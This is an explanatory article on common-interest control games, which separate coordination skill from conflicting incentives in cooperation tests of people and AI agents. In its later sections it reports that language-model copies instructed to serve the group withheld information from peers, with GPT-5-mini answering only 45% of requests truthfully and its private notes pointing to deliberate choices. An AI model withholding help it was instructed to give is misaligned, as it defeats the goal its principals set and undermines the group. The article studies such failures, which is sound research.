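# Common-interest control games: separating coordination skill from conflicting motives in tests of cooperation

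## Why does poor cooperation not show that an agent is unwilling?

Researchers use games to test whether people, or AI systems, will work together when their interests partly conflict, so that each member of a group can gain by leaving the effort to the others. A group may do badly in such a game because its members are unwilling to cooperate or because they are unable to organise themselves. A common-interest control game helps separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and giving every member the same reward. Nobody can then gain by letting the others down, so a failure that persists must come from something other than conflicting payoffs.

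Suppose two workers run an orchard together. Apples grow only while water runs through a ditch, and the ditch silts up unless somebody clears it. Each worker earns a coin for every apple they pick and nothing for clearing. If one clears while the other picks, and they swap at noon, the day's harvest is 100 apples. Two pairs of workers each harvest only 40. In the first pair, both are happy to take a turn at the ditch, but they never settle whose turn it is, so they both clear and then both pick. The second pair could easily coordinate their turns, but each worker earns more by picking while the other clears, so each waits for the other to clear the ditch and the water stops.

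An observer who knows only the figure of 40 cannot tell the pairs apart. Even watching them may not help much, since a worker standing under a tree with the ditch blocked may be shirking or may think it is the other worker's turn.

Psychologists met the same problem in an early rope-pulling experiment by Ringelmann, which *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes. Men pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force, but three together managed 160 kg and eight together 248 kg, less than half the total expected from eight men pulling separately. Ivan Steiner, who studied group productivity, attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination. The figures fit his explanation well, since the shortfall is between nine and ten kilograms for every pair of people who have to pull in time with each other.

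Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tested that explanation. They first repeated the experiment with students and found that pairs pulled at 91% of their solo level, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. Then they blindfolded 36 men one at a time and put confederates behind them, who grunted and swayed the rope but did not pull. Each man was pulling alone, so poor timing could not reduce his pull. It still fell to about 85% of its solo level when he believed that two or more others were helping. By these numbers, most of the loss came from reduced effort, even though the coordination account had fitted the totals well.

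The subtraction is not exact. Ingham and colleagues warn that the procedures of their two studies differed slightly, and their footrests and fixed rope had already removed some of the clumsiness that Ringelmann's men must have faced. Latane and colleagues add that the men who were not pulling stood and watched, so a man pulling "alone" had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it. But the design was sound in principle. It removed the chance of bad coordination and measured the remaining loss of effort. A common-interest control instead removes the conflict of interest and measures the remaining failure of coordination.

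### The terms

*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) defines a game as any interaction in which two or more decision makers choose how to act, the outcome depends on all their choices, and each has consistent preferences among the outcomes. Two drivers who meet in a narrow lane are playing a game in this sense. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, such as 1 for getting past and 0 for a crash. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the right.

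In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The group total is the sum of all players' payoffs, which here is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does.

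In a common-interest game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. Colman and Gold's simplest case is the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each choose H or L without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L and nothing if they differ. Players can want the same thing without having a common interest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, point out that two agents may both want a prize that only one can win, which makes their preferences symmetric but opposed. A common-interest game requires identical preferences, like those of teammates who win the prize together or not at all.

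Colman and Gold use the term more loosely, for any game with one outcome that is best for everybody. This includes the Stag Hunt, where two hunters who pursue a stag together get 9 each, but a hunter who hunts a hare instead gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. The Stag Hunt would make a poor control because a hunter can still play safe in a way that harms the other.

The orchard's total depends on both competence and cooperative disposition. Competence is the ability to find and carry out the joint behaviour that yields a high group total; the pair who could run the rota have it. Cooperative disposition is the tendency to act for the group when the agent has to give something up to do so, as when a worker clears the ditch, unpaid, while the other picks. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between how far agents want to cooperate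 and whether they have the capabilities and conditions that make cooperation possible. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) sets out a scale of cooperativeness for AI systems that assumes no limit on the decision-maker's capability affects the decision. A tester has to make sure this assumption holds or correct for its failure.

### What the control removes, and what can still go wrong

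In the orchard, a simple control could be to put all the apples in one basket and pay each worker half of the takings. There are other ways to convert payoffs, and they are not all equivalent. The second pair now gains nothing by waiting and should pick close to 100 apples, while the first pair still picks 40. The rise in each pair's total is the starting point for working out how much of its failure came from a lack of skill and how much from incentives.

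A common-interest control removes conflicting motives only if the shared payoff covers what the players care about. Equal pay gives them the same financial interest, but they can still have conflicting interests over effort. If two workers split their takings equally, the one who clears a ditch still works harder than the one who picks apples. The rope-pullers had no competing wages and were all told to pull as hard as they could, yet they slackened.

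Even when players' interests are identical, standard game theory cannot show that both will choose H in the Hi-Lo game. H is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose H, and the other player's choice depends on the same kind of expectation. Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose H or L does not solve the problem. H would then be worth 1 on average and L only a half, so a player would choose H. But the other player can reason the same way and will then choose H for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

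Nearly everyone chooses H anyway. One explanation is team reasoning, a theory that Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions. A team reasoner asks "What would be best for us, and what is my part in it?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?" Both players see that the pair does best if both choose H, so each chooses H. One rival explanation is that most people reason only a step or two ahead and treat the other player as choosing more or less at random. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments in 2010 to separate this explanation from team reasoning, and one favoured team reasoning while the other favoured the rival.

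A shared reward gives the players in a control game a common aim, but they may still lack a way of reasoning from that aim to an action. Colman and Gold note that adding the players' payoffs together in Hi-Lo produces only another Hi-Lo game with larger numbers. Team reasoning may also fail where no single outcome is best. The orchard has two equally good rotas, since either worker could clear first, and asking what is best for both workers does not settle which one to use. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found this weakness in language models. It paired copies of the same model in simple games, and the copies tended to do well where they had to match each other's choice and badly where they had to take different roles. Identical reasoning helped them match but gave them no way to settle which copy would take which role.

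In Bacharach's version of team reasoning, a player who adds up the payoffs may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when sure that the other will defect, because the two players' payoffs then total 5, compared with 2 if both defect. Such a player already treats the mixed-motive game as the common-interest one, so the control would not change their behaviour. Sugden's team reasoners, by contrast, cooperate only when they have some assurance that the others will too.

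### What a reward is

"Give everyone the same reward" means different things for different subjects.

Experimenters can pay the same person to play under both rules, but pay is only part of what people value. Psychologists have long found that some players try to maximise their own payoff, some the joint payoff and some their lead over the other player. Somebody who cares only about finishing ahead can't do so when all payoffs are equal, so they may play carelessly in the control. These motives also shift with the wording. Colman and Gold describe a 1968 experiment in which Messick and McClintock manipulated them partly by calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent". An experimenter who changes the pay rule and also starts talking about "your team" has therefore made two changes that could affect how people play.

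A reinforcement-learning agent is a program trained by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. Changing the reward means training again, which produces a different agent. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) illustrates this with Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to study teamwork. A language model wrote successive reward functions, and the agents trained on the later ones behaved differently. In one kitchen, for example, the link between the two agents' actions grew stronger. With such agents, a common-interest control compares two sets of agents trained on different rewards, whereas with people it can compare the same group under two sets of rules. A low score in the control may then reflect trouble in learning. When every agent receives the same reward, each has to work out whose action produced it. Hammond and colleagues list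 this difficulty, known as credit assignment, among the causes of failed coordination.

With language-model agents, the tester usually describes the reward in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The same model can therefore play both versions, which is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but it may not pursue the reward described. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that needed information held by other copies. Asking for and sending information were free, and the prompt told every copy to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Each copy's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information did not change it. The payoffs were therefore not identical, and this was not strictly a common-interest game. The best possible play completed about 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed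 34.

The same experiment produced a pattern similar to the two pairs in the orchard. GPT-5-mini reached 39% of the best possible total and Gemini-2.5-Flash 31%. When software answered every request truthfully, so that the models only had to ask and submit, GPT-5-mini rose to 95% while Gemini-2.5-Flash fell to 26%. When software made the requests and the models had to answer them, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86% and GPT-5-mini only 19%. GPT-5-mini could do the work but did not share reliably, while Gemini-2.5-Flash shared but could not organise its own work. However, a simple habit of withholding does not explain why GPT-5-mini did worse with automatic requests than without them. The large number of requests may itself have changed how the model behaved.

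### Two failures and their remedies

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. For miscoordination, they propose better communication, shared conventions and better models of what other agents will do. Their proposals for conflict include incentives that agents offer one another, credible commitments, outside rules and cooperative dispositions.

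In an example of the first failure, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. A bonus for letting the ambulance through would not have helped, because it would not have resolved the conflict between their conventions.

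Their definition of conflict, however, classifies failures by the type of game, not by cause. It covers any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. One of their examples is GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Either greed or mistakes in calculating how fast fish breed could explain that result, so a control is needed to tell them apart.

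The cause of poor cooperation also affects whether it makes sense to wait for better systems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own ends. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its group's output (r = 0.16), but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a sizeable correlation in either direction.

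They also tested two remedies. A small bonus for each truthful piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output but raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's by only 10%. Explicit instructions to request what you need, send what others ask for and submit at once raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's output by 21%. These results fit the earlier diagnoses of the two models. But GPT-5-mini, which had seemed to be withholding information, gained more from the instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%), perhaps because telling a model to send what others ask for reduces reluctance as well as confusion.

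## How is a mixed-motive game turned into a common-interest one?

The simplest conversion changes only the payoffs. The tester adds up what all the players would have earned and gives each player that sum, or the average. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a team reward. In the orchard, a harvest of 100 apples would earn each worker 100 coins under the sum, or 50 under the average. The sum and the average give players the same preferences, because dividing every payoff by the same number does not change their order, though the size of the numbers can matter to a program that learns from them. The available actions, the order of moves and what each player knows can all stay the same. The group total also stays the same if the tester keeps counting it under the original rules, so it is still 100 when both workers receive 100 coins for 100 apples.

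Researchers have also tried less drastic changes. They have let players keep part of their reward and share the rest, raised the return on cooperation until cooperating benefits the individual, or made helping free while instructing the agents to serve the group. These changes usually leave the players with different payoffs, which affects what a control can rule out.

### Adding up the payoffs

A mixed-motive game can be turned into a common-interest one by giving each player the sum of all players' payoffs. One version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, a section of an open textbook, labels, in that order, the temptation, the reward, the punishment and the sucker's payoff. With summed rewards, a player whose partner cooperates gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets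 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is better either way, so neither player has to guess what the other will do, and the control doesn't test coordination. A pair that still does badly has misunderstood the rules, failed to learn them, or cares about something other than the shared payoff.

If the temptation rises from 5 to 7, the original game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. But the shared payoffs become 6 if both cooperate, 7 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The pair now does best when exactly one player defects, so the two must choose different actions, with nothing in the payoffs to settle which of them should defect. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that copies of a language model tended to do badly at this kind of task. Two identical programs that can only choose at random, independently of each other, do best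 by each cooperating with probability 5/6, which gives an average shared payoff of about 6.17 instead of 7.

When both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma receive the sum of their payoffs, cooperation is the better choice in every case only if the temptation and the sucker's payoff add up to less than twice the reward and more than twice the punishment. Payoffs of 5 for temptation, 4 for reward, 3 for punishment and 0 for the sucker's payoff fail the second condition, because 5 + 0 is less than 6. The shared payoffs are then 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a mixed outcome and 6 for mutual defection, so a player who expects the partner to defect should defect too, even though both want the 8. This resembles the Hi-Lo game, where two players with identical interests can settle on the worse of two equilibria.

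In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film. Suppose each gets 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other's and nothing for going alone. If each player instead receives the sum of both payoffs, both get 3 for meeting at either place and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either place is still an equilibrium, but the players no longer disagree about which is better. This change may not help them meet much more often. The original game has another equilibrium, in which each player picks their own favourite two times in three and they meet 44% of the time. In the converted game, if each tosses a coin to choose, they meet 50% of the time.

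In the Stag Hunt, summing the two hunters' payoffs can change which choice is less risky. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the hare is less risky. After summing, each hunter gets 8 if both hunt the stag, 3 if they split up, and 6 if both hunt hares. The same hunter now expects 5.5 from the stag and 4.5 from the hare.

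Both equilibria remain after the conversion, but the good one is easier to reach. A hunter should pursue the stag only if the chance that the partner will do so is above 3/4 in the original game, or above 3/8 in the converted game. The conversion halves the threshold in every Stag Hunt of this form because a hunter who catches nothing now receives the value of the partner's hare.

| Game | Original payoffs | Shared payoff after summing | Coordination problem |
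|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, temptation 5 | 3 each if both cooperate; 5 and 0 if one defects; 1 each if both defect | 6; 5; 2 | Removed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, temptation 7 | 3 each if both cooperate; 7 and 0 if one defects; 1 each if both defect | 6; 7; 2 | Created |
| Battle of the sexes | 2 and 1 if they meet; 0 each if they do not | 3; 0 | Kept |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each for the stag; 0 and 3 if they split up; 3 each for hares | 8; 3; 6 | Eased |

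A conversion can therefore remove, create, preserve or ease a coordination problem, and the game's name alone is not enough to predict which. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who study how sharing rewards can resolve social dilemmas, use a Stag Hunt in which two hare hunters get only 1 each. The shared payoff is 8 if both players hunt the stag, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does and the coordination problem disappears. Anybody who plans a control should work out the converted payoffs first, because a group's success in the control shows only that it can solve whatever problem remains after the conversion.

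The Stag Hunt result is also useful outside testing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained reinforcement-learning agents in Stag Hunt games and made one agent value its partners' rewards as well as its own. Groups that included such an agent were more likely to reach the good outcome, and the change could raise that agent's own payoff in the long run. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because an agent that values the sum of the payoffs needs only half as much confidence in its partner before hunting the stag as a selfish one would, even if the partner's own threshold has not moved.

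### Sharing part of the reward

Willis and colleagues imagine villagers who can all cut trees in the same forest. Each villager keeps the wood they cut, but a degraded forest harms everybody. If the villagers sign a contract to give one another a fixed share of their wood, each gains less from cutting one more tree. Each also gains something from leaving the forest to grow, because they will receive a share of the others' future harvests.

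This is reward exchange. Each of n players keeps a share s of their own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If r_i is player i's reward under the original rules, the reward after the exchange is

U_i = s r_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (the sum of the other players' rewards).

At s = 1, players exchange nothing and keep all of their own rewards. At s = 1/n, each player receives an equal share of every player's reward, including their own, so they all get the same team reward, the average of all the rewards.

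Sharing payoffs can make cooperation each player's best choice before it makes their payoffs equal. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 keeps a share s of their own payoff and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5s, so cooperating is better when s is below 3/5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 4/5. If each player keeps 55%, both conditions hold and a selfish player will cooperate. But a player who defects against a cooperator still gets 2.75 and leaves the cooperator with 2.25. This is an aligned-incentive game, in which each player's own best action is also best for the group. It becomes a common-interest game, in which both players always receive the same payoff, only when each keeps half.

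Willis and colleagues measure how badly individual and group incentives conflict by the largest share of rewards that players can keep while cooperation is still in their interest. They call this share the symmetrical self-interest level. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the partner 3 and defecting gives the defector 1, and the level is 3/4. If more players join and each cooperator's gift is spread over the whole group, the level falls to 3/5 with three players and, by their formula, 1/4 with ten, because each player has a smaller stake in any one person's success. If the players instead form a ring in which each cooperator helps a single neighbour, they can keep 3/4 however large the ring grows, provided that each sends the remaining quarter to the neighbour whose choice affects them.

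Partial sharing can also produce partial cooperation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a public-goods game, in which players pay into a common fund that grows and is shared by everyone. Each player has a dollar, and the early part of each contribution grows more than the rest. Suppose there are four players, and the first 50 cents from each triple while the next 50 double. By the paper's formula, players give nothing if the share s of their own reward that they keep is above 3/4, the first 50 cents if s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and the whole dollar if s is below 1/2. All four players therefore want full contribution well before s falls to 1/4, where the exchange reaches the team reward.

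However, reward exchange applies the same terms to every player, so when players need different roles, it doesn't determine who takes which. The 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues shows this with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. The players can be pictured as a society deciding whether to pay tax. Public spending does more good than private spending up to a point, after which the government starts to waste the money. The players' combined reward is 6 if all three pay and 7 if exactly two do. When the players keep 3/5 of their rewards, there is an equilibrium for each of the three possible pairs of payers, and the players still have to settle on one.

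Unequal transfers can solve that problem. If the players agree in advance which one of them will defect, suitable transfers make each player's assigned action the best choice whatever the others do. This is attractive as a remedy, but it would not work as a control, because the tester wants to know whether the players can work out their roles and this contract has already assigned them.

### Aligned payoffs are not identical payoffs

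An experimenter can also make cooperation pay by raising its return. Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, compares two versions of a public-goods game for two people. Each has 30 tokens and chooses whether to contribute 0, 10, 20 or 30 of them. Every contributed token returns m tokens to each player, including the one who gave it, so a player who contributes c_i while the partner contributes c_j ends up with

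30 − c_i + m(c_i + c_j).

In the dilemma, m is 0.6, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.4 on balance, but the partner gains 0.6 and the pair is better off overall. In the other version, m is 1.2, so the contributor gains too. Gavassa Pérez, like many economists, calls this version a common interest game. Under the stricter definition it is an aligned-incentive game, because the players' payoffs can differ.

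With the higher return, each contributed token earns the giver 0.2 and the partner 1.2, so the giver falls one token behind. If one player contributes all 30 tokens and the other contributes none, the contributor finishes with 36 and the partner with 66. The contributor is still better off than if neither had contributed, when they would have had 30.

A player who cares only about their own tokens will contribute everything, but one who dislikes being behind may not. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people subtract something from their own payoff for every unit by which they trail another person, and usually a smaller amount for every unit by which they lead. Gavassa Pérez applies the model to this game and finds that a player will contribute exactly as much as the partner if being one token behind bothers the player more than losing 0.2 tokens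 would. If the partner contributes nothing, the player also contributes nothing, forgoing a profit of 6 tokens to avoid trailing by 30.

Resentment can have a similar effect. Gavassa Pérez also applies a model of reciprocity, in which people return kindness and unkindness. When m is 1.2, giving less than 30 tokens makes both players poorer, so any smaller contribution counts as unkind in the model. A second mover who cares enough about reciprocity will respond by contributing nothing, which leaves both players poorer still. Aligned incentives do not rule out such motives, though experiments would have to show how often people act on them.

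Paying both players the sum or average of their payoffs leaves less room for competitive motives. Suppose m, the return to each player from a contributed token, stays at 0.6 and each player receives the average of the two payoffs. Each contributed token then raises the pair's total by 0.2, so both players gain 0.1, whoever contributed it. Neither player can fall behind in tokens, and a player who punishes the other loses the same amount. The control also keeps the group totals of the dilemma, which run from 60 tokens with no contributions to 72 with full contributions. Raising m to 1.2 instead would increase the full-contribution total to 144. If people contribute more in that version, they may be responding to the larger prize as well as to the change in incentives.

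Making help free ensures that a player loses nothing by cooperating, but it doesn't add a private reward for doing so. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, with ten copies of a language model, a copy that sent information also kept it, and only the recipient paid a penalty if the information was false. A copy that maximized only its own revenue would have been indifferent between sending the truth, sending a falsehood and sending nothing, although it was prompted to serve the group. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap.

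Their design has the practical advantage that the best policy can be stated in a sentence, so a failure can hardly be blamed on strategic difficulty. But a copy whose behaviour reflects some concern with rank still has a reason to withhold, especially as the copies could normally see how many tasks the others had completed. Crediting every copy with a tenth of the group's revenue would have made the payoffs identical and removed that reason. The sender's bonus that Yadav and colleagues tried instead gives each copy a private reason to help, which aligns the incentives but leaves the payoffs unequal.

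### Separating the common interest from the conflict

There is an exact way to describe what a team reward takes out of a game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide any two-player game with monetary payoffs into a part in which the players have the same interests and a part in which they are direct opponents. If an outcome gives the first player A and the second player B, then

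(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The common part of the game gives each player half the sum of the two players' payoffs. The zero-sum part gives each player half the amount by which they are ahead, or takes away half the amount by which they are behind, so one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Only one such split is possible, because adding the two players' payoffs cancels the zero-sum part and leaves twice the common part.

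In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the common part is worth 3 to each player if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. In the zero-sum part, a lone defector gains 2.5 and the cooperator loses 2.5, while both players get 0 if they make the same choice. Defecting therefore always raises a player's zero-sum payoff by 2.5. It lowers the player's common payoff by 0.5 if the partner cooperates and by 1.5 if the partner defects. The net gain from defecting is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, the same as in the original game.

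Averaging the rewards keeps the common part and discards the zero-sum part, while reward exchange keeps the common part and shrinks the zero-sum part. For two players, U_i equals the average reward plus (2s − 1) times the player's payoff in the zero-sum part. If each player keeps 3/4 of their reward, half of the conflict remains, and if each keeps half, none does. At the threshold of 3/5 calculated earlier, one fifth remains, which reduces the 2.5 in the zero-sum part to 0.5, just enough to cancel the benefit of cooperating with a cooperator. With more players, the zero-sum part is each player's distance from the group average, and exchange multiplies it by (ns − 1)/(n − 1).

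Kalai and Kalai were interested in bargaining and did not design their split for testing. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor can set up at an airport with 80 customers or on a beach with 200, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Each does better on the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, and the first earns $300 and the second $100. Together they make $400, but they could make $680 if the first vendor took the beach and the second took the airport.

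The second vendor would earn only $80 at the airport and will not go there without compensation. Kalai and Kalai find the payment by solving the two parts of the game separately. The best outcome in the common part is worth $340 to each vendor. In the zero-sum part, the first vendor wins $100 from the second when both play as well as possible. The first vendor should therefore end up with $440 and the second with $240, so the first pays the second $160 a day to work at the airport. The solution requires payments between the players and binding agreements, and it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both.

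A common-interest control uses only the first half of this calculation, the common part. Here that changes the task, because neither vendor needs to predict the other's choice in the original game, but both do in the common part. There, both vendors get $340 if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, $220 if they do the opposite, $200 if both choose the beach, and $80 if both choose the airport. Either way of splitting up is an equilibrium, so vendors who share their takings could end up in the worse one.

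Game theorists sometimes describe a mixed-motive game as equivalent to a common-interest one. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if any player who changes strategy while the others keep theirs gains or loses the same amount in both games. A game equivalent in this sense to a common-interest game is a potential game.

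The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these. An equivalent common-interest game gives both players 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. Switching to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, just as in the original. But the best outcome in the common-interest game is mutual defection. The equivalence preserves each player's selfish incentives but not the effect of a choice on the other player, which causes all the harm in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A control has to preserve the group total, so this kind of equivalent game can't serve as one.

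### Which measure of the group's success?

Adding payoffs assumes that a unit is worth the same to every player. That is reasonable for coins or apples but not for every payoff table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from payoffs that rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. On that reading, a temptation of 5 and a temptation of 7 describe the same game. But after summing, the players get the highest total by both cooperating if the temptation is 5, and by having exactly one of them defect if it is 7. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to build the control.

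The choice of units for each player also matters. Tripling the first player's payoffs in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma does not change that player's incentives, but the total payoff becomes 12 if both cooperate and 15 if only the first player defects. The apparent best outcome for the group shifts from mutual cooperation to the first player defecting alone, even though only the units have changed. Willis and colleagues therefore allow players to exchange rewards only in a common currency that all players value equally.

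Even with a common currency, the sum is only one way to judge how well a group has done. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, and a tester could follow him by paying every player the lowest individual payoff. This also creates a common-interest game, but the best behaviour may be different. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would get 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 if only one cooperated. Each player now needs some confidence that the other will cooperate, because cooperating alone is worse for both than mutual defection. This makes the game a version of Hi-Lo, whereas paying both players the sum left them nothing to coordinate. If the temptation payoff is raised to 7, the sum is highest when only one player defects, but the minimum is still highest when both cooperate.

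The public-goods game with a return of 0.6 shows the same thing. If both players receive the sum of their payoffs, every contributed token adds 0.2, so each should contribute everything, whatever the other does. If they both receive the minimum, they get the payoff of whoever contributed more. Contributing a token beyond the partner's level lowers the minimum by 0.4, while catching up with a more generous partner raises it by 0.6 per token, so each player should match the other. It is an equilibrium for both to contribute 0, 10, 20 or 30 tokens, with payoffs of 30, 32, 34 and 36 respectively, and the pair has to coordinate to reach the highest.

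For the hot-dog vendors, the choice of measure determines who goes where. Maximizing the sum of their earnings sends the first vendor to the beach and the second to the airport, because the first makes more from each customer. They would then earn $600 and $80 in the original game. Maximizing the minimum swaps their places, for earnings of $240 and $200, because the lower earner then gets more than $80. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Kalai and Kalai calculate that if both vendors would otherwise go to the beach, this solution has them toss a coin between the two arrangements, for average earnings of $420 and $140.

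A tester may have good reason to care about fairness, but the payment and the score need to use the same measure. Suppose vendors paid according to the minimum learn to send the second vendor to the beach every day. They have coordinated perfectly on the task they were set, but their group total is $440 out of a possible $680. A tester who judged them by that total would mistake an effect of the payment rule for a lack of skill.

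## How much of the failure is skill, and what does the rest measure?

Once a tester scores both versions of a game by the same group total, three numbers describe how well a group of agents did. B is the best total that any group could reach, C is the total these agents reach when they all receive the same reward, and M is the total they reach in the mixed-motive game. C is their competence baseline. Then

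B − M = (B − C) + (C − M).

The total shortfall, B − M, is what the agents fail to achieve in the mixed-motive game. The skill shortfall, B − C, is what they still fail to achieve when their interests don't conflict. The incentive gap, C − M, is the further loss when each agent receives its own reward.

Suppose the best total is 100 and two systems of agents each reach 50 in the mixed-motive game. With a common reward, the first reaches 80 and the second 55.

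| | Best total | Common-interest total | Mixed-motive total | Skill shortfall | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Second system | 100 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Removing the conflict of interest raises the first system's score by 30 points and the second's by only 5, so the second system mostly needs to get better at coordinating.

These totals are averages over repeated games, so each has some error. If the first system's averages of 80 and 50 each have a standard error of 4, and the two sets of games are independent, the gap of 30 has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The true gap plausibly lies between 19 and 41. With the same errors, the second system's true gap could easily be zero, since its measured gap is only 5.

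An error in the competence baseline shifts the skill shortfall and the incentive gap in opposite directions. If the first system's true baseline is 84 instead of 80, its skill shortfall falls to 16 and its incentive gap rises to 34. A tester who underestimates what the agents can do together will therefore attribute some of the losses caused by incentives to a lack of skill.

### The assumptions behind the subtraction

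The equation holds for any three numbers, but to read one part as skill and the other as incentives, a tester has to assume four things: both versions of the game need the same skills, the best total is known, the agents pursue the reward they receive, and each part would stay the same size if the other were removed.

The two versions often require different skills. For example, if the hot-dog vendors share their takings and fail to coordinate, their competence baseline is low because of a problem the original game didn't contain. If a game is too long for a tester to work out the converted payoffs, the tester can still check whether the agents fail at the same step in both versions.

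Agents may also ignore the reward. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was instructed to serve the group. It submitted 95% of the tasks for which it had all the information, but truthfully answered only 45% of the requests it received. In a common-interest control, such withholding would count towards the skill shortfall. Yadav and colleagues also read 8,807 private notes that the models wrote before acting, and concluded that the weaker groups failed mainly because of deliberate choices rather than misunderstanding. They add that the notes may rationalise choices without causing them.

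An agent that ignores its reward in both versions will behave the same way in each and have an incentive gap of zero, whatever its attitude to its partners. A tester can check for this by giving the agent a very easy single-player task, changing which action earns the reward, and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour to match.

The results for OpenAI's o3-mini show that the effects of fixing each part of a failure may not add up to the whole. Groups of o3-mini completed 50.4% as many tasks as a scripted group that always asked, answered and submitted. When software answered every request, the figure rose by 41.7 points, to 92.1%. When software made the requests instead, the figure fell by 33.2 points, to 17.2%. If failures to request and failures to answer were independent, the two changes would add up to the missing 49.6 points, but they add up to only 8.5. Neither change altered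 the rewards, but skill and incentives can interact in the same way.

The incentive gap measures how many points agents lose to conflict at their present level of skill. Suppose fully skilled agents who each pursued their own reward would reach only 40 in the mixed-motive game, because they would be better at exploiting one another. They would then lose 60 points to conflict, compared with 30 for the first system now. If that system became fully skilled with the same incentives, its total would fall from 50 to 40. A skill shortfall of 20 therefore does not mean that better skills would recover 20 points while the conflict remains.

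### Estimating the best total

In a small game, a tester can find the best total exactly by listing every combination of choices. Two players with two options each have four combinations, and ten players have 1,024. Over 20 rounds, those ten players have about 10^60 possible sequences, so testers usually have to estimate the best total in longer games.

One way to estimate this is to write a good policy by hand and measure its score. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 tasks as the ceiling, based on a script in which each agent requests all the information it is missing, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should complete 200 in 20 rounds. The script did slightly better because information spread as the game went on.

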